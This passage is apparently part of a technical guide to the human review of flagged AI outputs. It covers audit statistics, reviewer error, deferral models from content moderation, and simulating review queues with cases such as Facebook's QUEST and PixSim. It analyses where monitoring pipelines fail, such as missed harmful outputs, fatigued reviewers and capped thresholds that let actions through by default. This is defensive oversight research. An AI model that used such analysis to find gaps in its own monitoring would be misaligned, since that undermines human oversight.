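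The framework performs poorly when $L$ is set too low or too high. In a separate stress test, it certified unsafe thresholds up to 61% of the time when $L$ was set to half its true value, compared with 4% at the correct value. Setting $L$ 50% too high reduced the chance of certifying a safe threshold from 29.5% to 1.2%. Past data didn't help choose $L$ because the audits were too sparse to show how fast risk changed.

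A simpler rule, with no allowance for the age of evidence, needed 0.9 to 7.2 percentage points less human review. Deng attributes this to accounting for old evidence, but $L$ was zero in that comparison, so the difference presumably comes from how the two rules calculate their statistical limits. The tests also counted reviews without modelling queues. For card payments, people had to review 46% of cases on average and every case in the busiest 5% of periods.

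AI operators could use the same reasoning to decide which outputs can run without review, but they would need far stricter limits. Deng's strictest limit, 0.1% errors among approved payments, would allow about 95 harmful outputs a day past stage 1 in the example. A new model version can also change the error rate suddenly, which an allowance for gradual change may not cover. Starting a new audit window after each update would be safer, but it would require more human review until enough new labels arrive.

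### When reviews also train the classifier

Labels from human review are often used to train the classifier, so sending a case to reviewers improves later decisions, but it also lengthens the queue. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) models both effects. It cites Facebook figures of 60 billion posts a month for about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts each. Reviewers can therefore check only a tiny fraction of posts, and the choice of which ones largely determines what the classifier learns.

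In the model, posts arrive one at a time, and the classifier sees only a post's type, meaning the features it can extract. Each post has a hidden cost per period, which is positive if the post is harmful and negative if it is benign. The system decides whether to keep or remove the post for now, whether to add it to the review queue, and which queued post reviewers should read next. A reviewer sees the true cost, corrects the decision if necessary, and adds a label to the training data. Each type of post has a limited lifetime during which people view it, and a correction after that has no value.

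Compared with an all-knowing moderator, the system has three losses:

- Classification loss comes from choosing the wrong default for a type that the classifier doesn't yet understand.
- Idiosyncrasy loss is what remains under the right default, because some posts are exceptions to their type.
- Delay loss builds up while a post with the wrong decision waits for review.

Suppose 95% of videos do one unit of harm per period and 5% do one unit of good. Keeping them all does an average of 0.95 units of harm per video, and removing them all forgoes an average of 0.05 units of good. Of the 0.95 units lost by keeping them all, 0.05 are due to idiosyncrasy, because even the better default loses that much, and the other 0.90 are due to choosing the wrong default.

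Lykouris and Weng use these videos to show how a reasonable rule can fail. The rule estimates the value of a review optimistically for uncertain types, then weighs that estimate against the queue. The platform also has text posts, half of them harmful, which people view for 96 times as long as the videos. Reviewing a text post always looks more valuable, so the text queue stays longer and reviewers never check the videos. The classifier almost certainly never receives a video label and keeps all the videos.

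Their remedy is a second queue that holds at most one post at a time and takes priority. A post enters it if the classifier can't yet determine which default is better for that type of post. The number of these extra reviews grows only with the logarithm of time, so they soon take up very little capacity.

The main guarantee compares the system's average loss per period with a benchmark that knows every type's costs and loses nothing to waiting, but has limited reviewers. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the gap is at most

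$$w\sqrt{K\,\ell_{\max}} \;+\; \text{terms that shrink as the system gathers data},$$

where $K$ is the number of types, $\ell_{\max}$ is the longest lifetime, and $w$ is the length of the window within which the benchmark can shift review capacity. Under a policy with no human review, or one that sends everything to people, the gap can grow in proportion to $\ell_{\max}$ itself. If lifetimes become 100 times longer, the guaranteed gap grows tenfold instead of a hundredfold. Lykouris and Weng also prove that no fixed deterministic policy can avoid growth with the square root of the lifetime, even if it knows every type's average cost.

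The guarantee assumes that reviewers always see the true harm, that the operator knows the lifetimes and review speeds, that each type's mix of costs stays the same, and that costs don't have very heavy tails. AI agents could violate the last two assumptions, since attackers adapt and one action in a million may do most of the damage. The priority queue cannot replace random audits, because it stops sending outputs of a type for labelling once the classifier gives high confidence that the type is harmless on average, and stage 1's unflagged outputs are harmless 94,981 times out of 94,982.

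### When the reviewers are wrong

All these methods depend on the reviewers' labels, and because harm is rare, they are very sensitive to false alarms. Suppose auditors wrongly call one in 1,000 harmless outputs harmful. If they checked everything stage 1 let through, they would count about 96 misses a day instead of one, and would estimate stage 1's recall at 17% instead of 95%. In a daily audit of 1,000 outputs, only about one in 120 apparent misses would be real. Weighted audits make this worse, since one false alarm far below the threshold can count as hundreds of misses.

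A second reader can remove most of these false alarms with little extra work, because a daily audit of 1,000 outputs produces only about one apparent miss. If the two readers err independently, about 87% of the misses they both confirm are real. Under the same assumption, two readers who each recognise 80% of harmful cases will both recognise only 64%, so the estimate has to account for the harmful cases they don't both recognise.

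Harmful cases that auditors overlook bias the estimates the other way. If auditors find no harm in 1,000 cases, the upper limit is 0.3% if they recognise every harmful output, 0.375% if they recognise 80%, and 0.6% if they recognise half. They may miss a larger share in an audit than in ordinary review, because harm is much rarer among unflagged outputs than among escalated ones, and radiologists missed far more cancers when cancer was rare. Planting known harmful cases in the audit itself would show how many the auditors miss.

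Errors that reviewers share with the monitors are harder to correct. In this example, stage 1's true recall is 95%. If reviewers overlook 20% of harmful outputs whether or not stage 1 flagged them, its estimated recall is still 95%, because the counts of flagged and missed harmful outputs fall by the same proportion. But if reviewers recognise 80% of the harmful outputs it flagged and only 20% of those it missed, its estimated recall is 98.7%.

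The person who writes planted cases can also mislabel them. If one in ten cases labelled harmful is actually harmless, a monitor with 95% recall that correctly lets nearly all of those through will appear to have about 86% recall. In Deng's framework, auditors who miss a fifth of all fraud would make a 2.4% error rate look like 1.9%, just below the 2% limit.

In Lykouris and Weng's model, such errors can reverse what the classifier learns. Suppose 55% of a type's posts do one unit of harm and the rest do one unit of good, so the platform should remove all posts of that type. Reviewers who recognise only 80% of the harmful posts will label 44% of all the type's posts as harmful. The classifier will then wrongly learn to keep them all, and more reviews will only make it more confident.

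## How to build and check a simulation

Each formula so far handles one or two complications, such as bursts, priorities or office hours, but a real review team may face all of them in the same week. A discrete-event simulation, a program that steps through a system's events on a simulated clock, can model them together. However, its results are noisy, and a programming mistake can be mistaken for a finding.

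### When formulas stop being enough

Erlang C is still the right place to start. *SARC* (2026), a governance framework for AI agents, applies it to the cases that agents escalate to people. It compares the mean wait with the action's reversibility window, the time in which someone can still undo it. If the wait is longer, the operator has to add reviewers, escalate fewer cases, or block or deny such actions by default. Comparing averages hides the late cases, though. With three reviewers in the example, the mean wait is one hour, but 15% of cases wait more than two hours.

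Erlang C can supply that 15% as well. It stops being enough in other situations:

- Traffic changes faster than the queue settles. The example's queue with three reviewers needs two to three days to settle, while real traffic changes by the hour.
- Reviewers have overlapping skills, so a surge in one queue takes people away from another.
- A case's priority changes while it waits.
- Cases come back, for example because an agent tries again after a denial.
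- Reviewers become faster, slower or less accurate as their workload grows.

Some simulations move forward in fixed time steps instead of from event to event. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) updates its queue of agent escalations once per sprint, a planning period that usually lasts a few weeks. Each update adds the new escalations and subtracts the ones that people resolved. Steps this long are suitable for estimating yearly costs, but they can't show whether a review finished within two hours.

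Researchers have also simulated queues of computer-security alerts, usually with strong simplifications. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) includes one simulation with a simplified model of the analysts and another in which the threats never change.

### One case from arrival to log

The program keeps a list of future events, such as the next arrival or the end of a review. It jumps to the earliest one, updates the system, and adds any new events that follow from it.

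When a case arrives, the program first draws whether it is harmful, with a probability of 0.02% in the example. A harmful case also needs a kind of harm and a harm window. The simulated monitors and queue must never use this hidden information directly, because a real system wouldn't have it.

The program then generates the monitor scores. For the example's two monitors, it can draw two standard normal numbers and, if the case is harmful, add 3.29 to the first and 2.93 to the second. With both thresholds at 1.645, this gives the monitors their usual recalls of 95% and 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% each. Drawing the two numbers with a positive correlation makes the monitors err together more often, as in the Gaussian copula. The correlation can differ between harmful and harmless cases.

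A case that passes both thresholds joins the queue, and a free reviewer with the right skills takes the highest-priority case. The program draws a review time and a verdict, adds the time needed to act on the verdict, and checks whether the harm window is still open.

```
schedule the first arrival, shift change and monitor change
while events remain:
    move the clock to the next event

    if a case arrives:
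        draw its truth, kind of harm, harm window,
            review time and verdict number
        draw its monitor scores
        if all scores reach their thresholds: put it in the queue
        otherwise: log it as not escalated
        if the run has not ended: schedule the next arrival

    if a review ends:
        set the verdict from the verdict number and
            the reviewer's current accuracy
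        in time = (time since action + time to act) < harm window
        log the case and free the reviewer

    if a shift or a monitor changes:
        update it and schedule the next change

    while a free reviewer can take a waiting case:
        assign the case with the highest priority
        schedule the end of its review
```

This version describes after-the-fact review. For blocking review, the harm window starts only when the action runs, and the log should record how long harmless actions waited.

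For each day, the program can generate just the 250 or so harmless outputs that reach people and all 20 harmful ones, rather than all 100,000 outputs. This reduces the number of cases about 370-fold without changing the queue. If the threshold moves, the program must generate every harmless output that could reach people at the lowest setting.

Cases still waiting when arrivals stop should stay in the simulation until someone reviews them. Dropping them would remove some of the longest waits and make the team look faster than it is.

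### Warm-up and run length

A simulation that starts with an empty queue makes waits look too short. Averaged over ten days, the mean wait with three reviewers would come out about four and a half minutes below its true value of an hour. Repeating the ten-day run 1,000 times would reduce the random error to roughly a minute but would not remove the four-and-a-half-minute bias. The usual solution is to discard the statistics from a warm-up period, and two or three weeks would be a cautious choice here. A simulation of what happens after a particular surge needs no warm-up, because it can start from the actual backlog.

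Harm is so rare that runs have to be long. If the true recall is $R$, an estimate from $n$ independent harmful cases has a standard error of $\sqrt{R(1-R)/n}$. For the pipeline's recall of 68.4% and a standard error of one percentage point,

$$n = \frac{0.684 \times 0.316}{0.01^2} \approx 2{,}160.$$

At 20 harmful cases a day, that takes 108 simulated days.

Waiting times can take much longer to estimate, because cases that wait in the same backlog have similar waits. After those 108 days, the standard error of the mean wait in the Erlang model would be about 11 minutes with three reviewers and 20 seconds with four. With three reviewers, reducing it to three minutes takes about four years of simulated time, and twenty one-year runs would reduce it to about 1.3 minutes.

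*Design and Analysis of Simulation Experiments Using Three Simple Statistical Formulas* (Law, 2023) recommends repeated runs for most problems, with the warm-up removed where necessary. Each run gives one average, and the spread of these averages shows how precise the overall result is. The alternative, cutting one long run into batches, needs only one warm-up, but the batch averages can be correlated (*Automated and Distributed Statistical Analysis of Economic Agent-Based Models*, 2021). With three reviewers, day-long batches would be far too short, because Tuesday's backlog depends heavily on Monday's.

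If the stage rates are fixed, the pipeline's plain recall is their product and doesn't need a simulation. For timely recall, the program can save time by adding harmful cases that take up no reviewer time and recording the wait each would have had. This provides many more harmful cases without lengthening the queue, though it can't make up for simulating too few backlogs. Raising the prevalence tenfold instead would overload the reviewers, sending them 154 more cases a day when they can handle only 21 more.

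### Comparing policies on the same cases

To compare two policies, an operator should run both on the same simulated cases. This technique, called common random numbers, prevents one policy from scoring better just because it was tested on an easier simulated month.

Suppose the operator tightens the second monitor's false-positive rate from 5% to 4%, which lowers the pipeline's recall from 68.4% to 66.9%. With 2,160 harmful cases drawn separately for each setting, the standard error of the difference is 1.4 percentage points, about as large as the difference itself. If both settings use the same cases, scores and random numbers for the verdicts, only cases that score between the two thresholds can have different results, and the standard error falls to 0.26 points. Separate runs would need about 30 times as many cases to match that precision.

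Each case must keep the same random numbers from run to run. If the program draws review times in the order reviews begin, a change in priorities gives every case a different review time and loses much of the benefit. The pseudocode avoids this by drawing each case's review time and verdict number when the case arrives.

The gain is often smaller than in this example. *A Hybrid Tabu Scatter Search Algorithm for Simulation-Based Optimization* (2025) reports that common random numbers reduced the variance by only 10.2% in a simulation of runway schedules. The technique helps most when both policies respond similarly to the same events.

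### Testing one assumption at a time

*An Introductory Tutorial on Verification and Validation of Simulation Models* (Sargent, 2015) distinguishes verification, which checks that the program correctly implements the model, from validation, which checks that the model is accurate enough for its intended use. Verification should come first, since there is little point in comparing a faulty program with a real pipeline.

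The first test is to run the program under the exact assumptions of Erlang C and check that it reproduces the known waits. With three reviewers, twenty runs of one year each should give a mean wait of one hour, to within about three minutes. The average backlog and wait should also satisfy Little's law, and every case that enters must appear in the log exactly once. Following a few cases through the program by hand can reveal mistakes that don't show up in the averages, such as a reviewer taking two cases at once.

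The operator can then relax one assumption at a time, starting from the same baseline. The figures in the second column come from earlier calculations, so they can also help check the program.

| Change to the baseline | Result to check against | Decision it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Cases arrive in groups of ten | mean wait of about six hours with three reviewers, 55 minutes with four | number of reviewers, grouping of related flags |
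| Monitors' scores on harmless cases have a correlation of 0.19 | about 517 cases a day reach people | number of reviewers, choice of second monitor |
| Eleven reviewers work only from 09:00 to 18:00 on weekdays | mean wait of about 28 hours | cover at night and at weekends |
| Reviewers recognise less harm as they read more cases | none, so try several curves | limit on cases per shift, threshold |
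| False alarms double for ten days | backlog of about 2,290 cases with three reviewers | spare capacity, ceiling on the threshold |

The operator should decide beforehand which results would change the decision. For example, suppose timely recall has to be at least 50%. In the baseline, three reviewers reach 42% and four reach 58%, so the operator needs four. A change that lowers the result for four reviewers to 45% would affect that decision, but one that lowers it to 55% would not, even if waits become much longer.

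For tired reviewers, Turan offers a simple curve. After $\ell$ reviews, a reviewer's reliability is

$$r(\ell) = \max\big(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0, \ell - C)\big).$$

Turan simulated a reviewer on 125 deliberately difficult agent actions. The reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first $C$ reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. With $C = 25$, escalating every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while the best setting escalated 64% of actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Escalating less worked better because the reviewer stayed more reliable, but this follows directly from the assumed decline in reliability, which Turan didn't fit to data on real people.

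With the example's 80% recognition rate, the curve gives an average of about 67% over a shift of 32 cases if $C$ is 10, and 79% if $C$ is 25. A limit on cases per shift could therefore be essential or almost pointless, depending on the value of $C$, which nobody has measured for this work. The curve also doesn't include recovery, so a simulation that covers several months needs a rule for when reviewers are fresh again. Some experts in the mammography data hardly got worse at all, so one of the curves to test should be flat.

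An operator can model a deteriorating monitor with the random switching between states from Wang and Rachev, but the bad spells should last longer than their average of five minutes. They write that deploying a repaired model can take hours to weeks, and a queue can absorb five bad minutes far more easily than five bad days. Their bad state raises the penalty for errors without changing the scores. In a monitoring pipeline, the bad state should increase the number of false alarms, misses, or both, and the simulated operator should learn of the change only after a delay.

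Testing assumptions one at a time can miss problems that arise only in combination. For example, reviewers might handle a burst of cases when they are fresh and a normal week when they are tired, but a burst that arrives when they are tired might start the loop in which missed cases create more work. Once the separate tests have shown which assumptions matter, the operator should test those together.

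### Facebook's replayed queues

The best-documented simulator of this kind of work is one that Facebook used to plan human review in content moderation. Makhijani, Shah and colleagues (2021) describe it in *QUEST* and say they knew of no earlier published simulation of a content-moderation system.

They rejected closed formulas, including the c-mu rule, partly because Facebook's arrival and review rates changed over time and its review capacity didn't always match the incoming work. The harm from a post also depended on how many people would view it and how severe it was, and nobody knew the severity until a reviewer had looked. The c-mu rule needs a smooth harm rate, but views come one by one, and the theory doesn't specify an interval over which to measure a rate. Live experiments were also difficult because reviewers served several queues, so changing one queue affected the others.

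QUEST replays historical jobs, each with its source, classifier score, final label and recorded review time. It also reproduces how each job moved through the system, including transfers between queues, pauses and reopenings. For staffing, it uses reviewers' login and logout times and the kinds of job each could handle. Paid hours overstate capacity, so Facebook estimated inactive time from signs such as no mouse or keyboard activity. To simulate more work or fewer reviewers, QUEST resamples the historical records.

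One example asks what happens if reviewers in Texas take over a queue from colleagues in India and the Philippines.

| | Reviewer hours | Hours of work | Utilisation | Mean turnaround |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current arrangement | 1,660 | 1,601 | 96.4% | 189 seconds |
| Queue moved to Texas | 1,660 | 1,653 | 99.6% | 1,343 seconds |

A rise of about three percentage points in utilisation makes turnaround seven times as long. It also cuts spare time from 59 hours to 7. Waits near full capacity are roughly proportional to one over the spare share, so they should rise about 8.4-fold. If a review takes a little over half a minute, the published turnaround times fit this rule almost exactly. A rough formula could therefore have warned Facebook against the move. The simulator was more useful for working out how schedules, skills and transfers produce such a load.

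QUEST can also tune the order of review. For urgent reports, Makhijani and colleagues tried the priority

$$p(t) = p_{\text{escalate}} + \alpha \cdot \text{commit}(t),$$

where $p_{\text{escalate}}$ is a classifier's estimate that the job will lead to an escalation, and $\text{commit}(t)$ grows with the time the job has waited. A larger $\alpha$ meant that fewer jobs missed their deadline but that escalated ones took longer. For instance, if $\alpha \cdot \text{commit}(t)$ grew by 0.1 an hour, a job with an estimate of 0.2 would overtake a new one with an estimate of 0.7 after five hours.

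In another test, the best policy depended on reviewer capacity. Facebook compared a strict ranking of three groups of queues with a rule that reserved 40% of assignments for the group with less valuable work. When reviewers were scarce, strict ranking produced more valuable reviews. With more capacity, the 60:40 split did better because it combined the two valuable groups instead of leaving one until last.

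These tests show what Facebook used the simulator for, but not how accurate it was. The plots omit the company's figures, so readers can see only the direction of each effect. Makhijani and colleagues also don't publish a comparison between simulated and actual waits.

### PixSim and a team of fraud analysts

*PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) reports the kinds of numbers that Facebook withheld, though for a different problem. It simulates fraud on Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system, where a completed transfer is final. A bank can let a payment through, block it, or hold it for an analyst for up to 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. If nobody decides in time, the payment goes through, so this is blocking review with a default of allowing the action. Roughly one payment in 18,000 is an accepted fraud case, which makes the harm even rarer than in the running example, where one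 output in 5,000 is harmful.

Zeimarani and colleagues took each parameter from a published source, fitted it to one published figure, or listed it as an assumption. They fitted four parameters to central-bank statistics for 2025 and checked them on simulated data that they hadn't used for fitting. In the full-scale test, the simulated official recovery scheme returned 9.6% of contested money, compared with 9.0% in reality. For early 2026, when the rules had changed, the model predicted a recovery rate of 11.4%, but the real rate was 14.2%. They left this misfit in place instead of adjusting parameters to remove it.

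This calibration doesn't cover the analysts. The researchers assumed that the median review takes six minutes and that an analyst stops 50% to 85% of the fraudulent payments they review, depending on the type of fraud. The good match for 2025 therefore supports PixSim's model of what happens to stolen money, but provides little evidence for its results on queues.

The main comparison is between two rules. The fixed rule sends payments that score above a threshold to analysts and automatically blocks those above a higher threshold. The capacity-aware rule sends fewer payments to analysts as the queue grows and never blocks any automatically. Without any intervention, victims lose 78.5% of the money at stake.

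| Condition | Money lost, fixed rule | Money lost, capacity-aware rule | Held payments that expire, fixed rule | Held payments that expire, capacity-aware rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six analysts, shifts matched to traffic | 12.1% | 22.1% | 2% | 1% |
| Six analysts, spread evenly over the day | 27.1% | 26.7% | 52% | 3% |
| Three analysts | 32.0% | 31.4% | 77% | 12% |
| Six analysts, noisy fraud scores | 31.2% | 74.6% | 1% | 99% |

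The fixed rule clearly wins when enough analysts work at the right times. It also wins when the types of fraud change over 90 days and when the scores lack the central bank's data on receiving accounts. Its advantage disappears with half the team or with shifts that don't match traffic. Perhaps the most useful result for other operators is that matching the same number of analyst hours to traffic reduced expired cases under the fixed rule from 52% to 2%.

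The last row shows the risk of putting a ceiling on a moving threshold. The capacity-aware threshold was capped at a score of 0.999. When noise pushed many scores above that value, the rule kept sending payments to a queue that analysts could never clear, and nearly all of them went through by default. A variant with no ceiling, which selected a share of the highest-ranked payments, lost 40.7% instead of 74.6%. A ceiling keeps dangerous cases from skipping review, but only if the default blocks the cases reviewers don't reach. The fixed rule failed at a higher level of noise, when it blocked about 423,000 legitimate payments.

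The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of reacting to the queue, because the rules also differ in whether they block automatically. A rule that did both might beat each of them, but PixSim didn't test one. The result also depends on the measure used. With three analysts, the capacity-aware rule stopped 40.2% of the victims' money before the first transfer went through, and the fixed rule stopped 24.4%. The fixed rule made up the difference by stopping thieves from moving the money on, which works in the simulation because every bank uses the same rule. A single bank that adopted the fixed rule couldn't count on later transfers being stopped.

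PixSim also shows why promising results need a second test. In the first ten runs with four analysts, the capacity-aware rule lost 4.6 percentage points less money than the fixed rule. The researchers then set a success criterion before making ten new runs. The difference shrank to 1.7 points, with a 95% interval from −1.6 to 5.1, so they didn't count the reversal as confirmed. An operator who tries dozens of thresholds and reports the best one also risks reporting a gain that shrinks in new runs.

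Because fraud is rare, the researchers added extra cases during development, but this made warning markers on accounts 50 to 135 times as common. They therefore trained the fraud scorer at the true rate and used that rate for all final results. PixSim also runs for a simulated year before it starts counting results, because its scores depend on each account's history.

### Replayed and synthetic cases

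QUEST replays real jobs, while PixSim generates synthetic payments. Replay preserves patterns that a modeller may not have noticed, such as review times that rise late in the day or flags that arrive together. Replay works well for testing changes to staffing or the order of review, because these changes mostly affect when someone reads a case.

Past records are less useful for questions about thresholds. If an operator lowers a threshold, people would review some cases that nobody reviewed before, and the records contain neither a verdict nor a review time for them. Assuming that these cases resemble the reviewed ones would probably make them look more harmful than they are. Records also can't show how an agent would have reacted to a different decision. If a simulated reviewer denies a command that the real system allowed, the log only contains what the agent did after the command was allowed.

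Synthetic cases have complete labels because the program records which ones are harmful, even if no monitor flags them. They can also include attacks that haven't happened yet. But the modeller chooses how hard the harm is to detect. In PixSim, the accounts that receive stolen money do little else, which makes them much easier to identify than real ones. Giving these accounts ordinary activity and balances raised recovery to 79%, far above the real rate of 9%.

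For a monitoring pipeline, it makes sense to combine recorded and synthetic cases. The operator can replay the harmless cases, which are plentiful and cause most of the workload, and insert synthetic harmful ones with a range of scores and harm windows. If the best policy changes with the kind of harm inserted, the operator knows which assumption to investigate first.

### Checking the model against a real pipeline

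Sargent advises modellers to set the required accuracy before building the model, or very early on, and to validate the model separately for each question it must answer. A simulation that predicts waiting times well enough to choose between three and four reviewers may be useless for estimating how much sabotage the pipeline misses.

The operator needs a record of when each action happened, what score each monitor gave it, when it entered the queue, when a reviewer opened and decided it, and when the decision took effect. The record should also include shifts, breaks and the reviewer's queue at the time. The operator can fit the model to one period, freeze it, and use it to predict a later one. The prediction should cover the longest waits and the backlog at different hours as well as the averages, because two models with the same mean wait can have very different timely recall.

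A month of real data gives only a rough estimate of a busy team's average wait. Even if the example's model were exactly right, the mean wait measured over 30 days with three reviewers would have a standard error of about 21 minutes around the true mean of an hour. With four reviewers, the standard error would be about 40 seconds. An operator with three reviewers could therefore reject a perfect model or accept a bad one. Replaying that month's actual arrivals, shifts and review times in the simulation solves much of this problem, because the simulated team gets the same bursts of cases as the real team and should have almost the same waits. A large difference would mean that the simulated rules for assigning cases are wrong.

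This test covers only the arrangement that was in place. A stronger test is to predict the effect of a planned change, such as a new shift pattern, before it takes effect. The simulation is meant to make such predictions, and a model that reproduces the past could still get them wrong.

A simulation's predictions of waiting times are much easier to validate than its predictions of how much harm the pipeline catches. Cases planted in both quiet and busy periods can test the simulation's assumptions about accuracy and workload, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests including replays of near misses. Harm windows may be the hardest input to check, because when reviewers stop an action in time, nobody finds out how much time they had left.

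Preferably, someone other than the builders of a simulation model should decide whether it is good enough. Sargent suggests leaving the decision to the model's users or, for large or high-risk projects, to an independent team that follows the work from the start. The model should be checked again after any change. In a monitoring pipeline, a new version of the AI system or of a monitor should count as a change, even if the simulation's code is unchanged.
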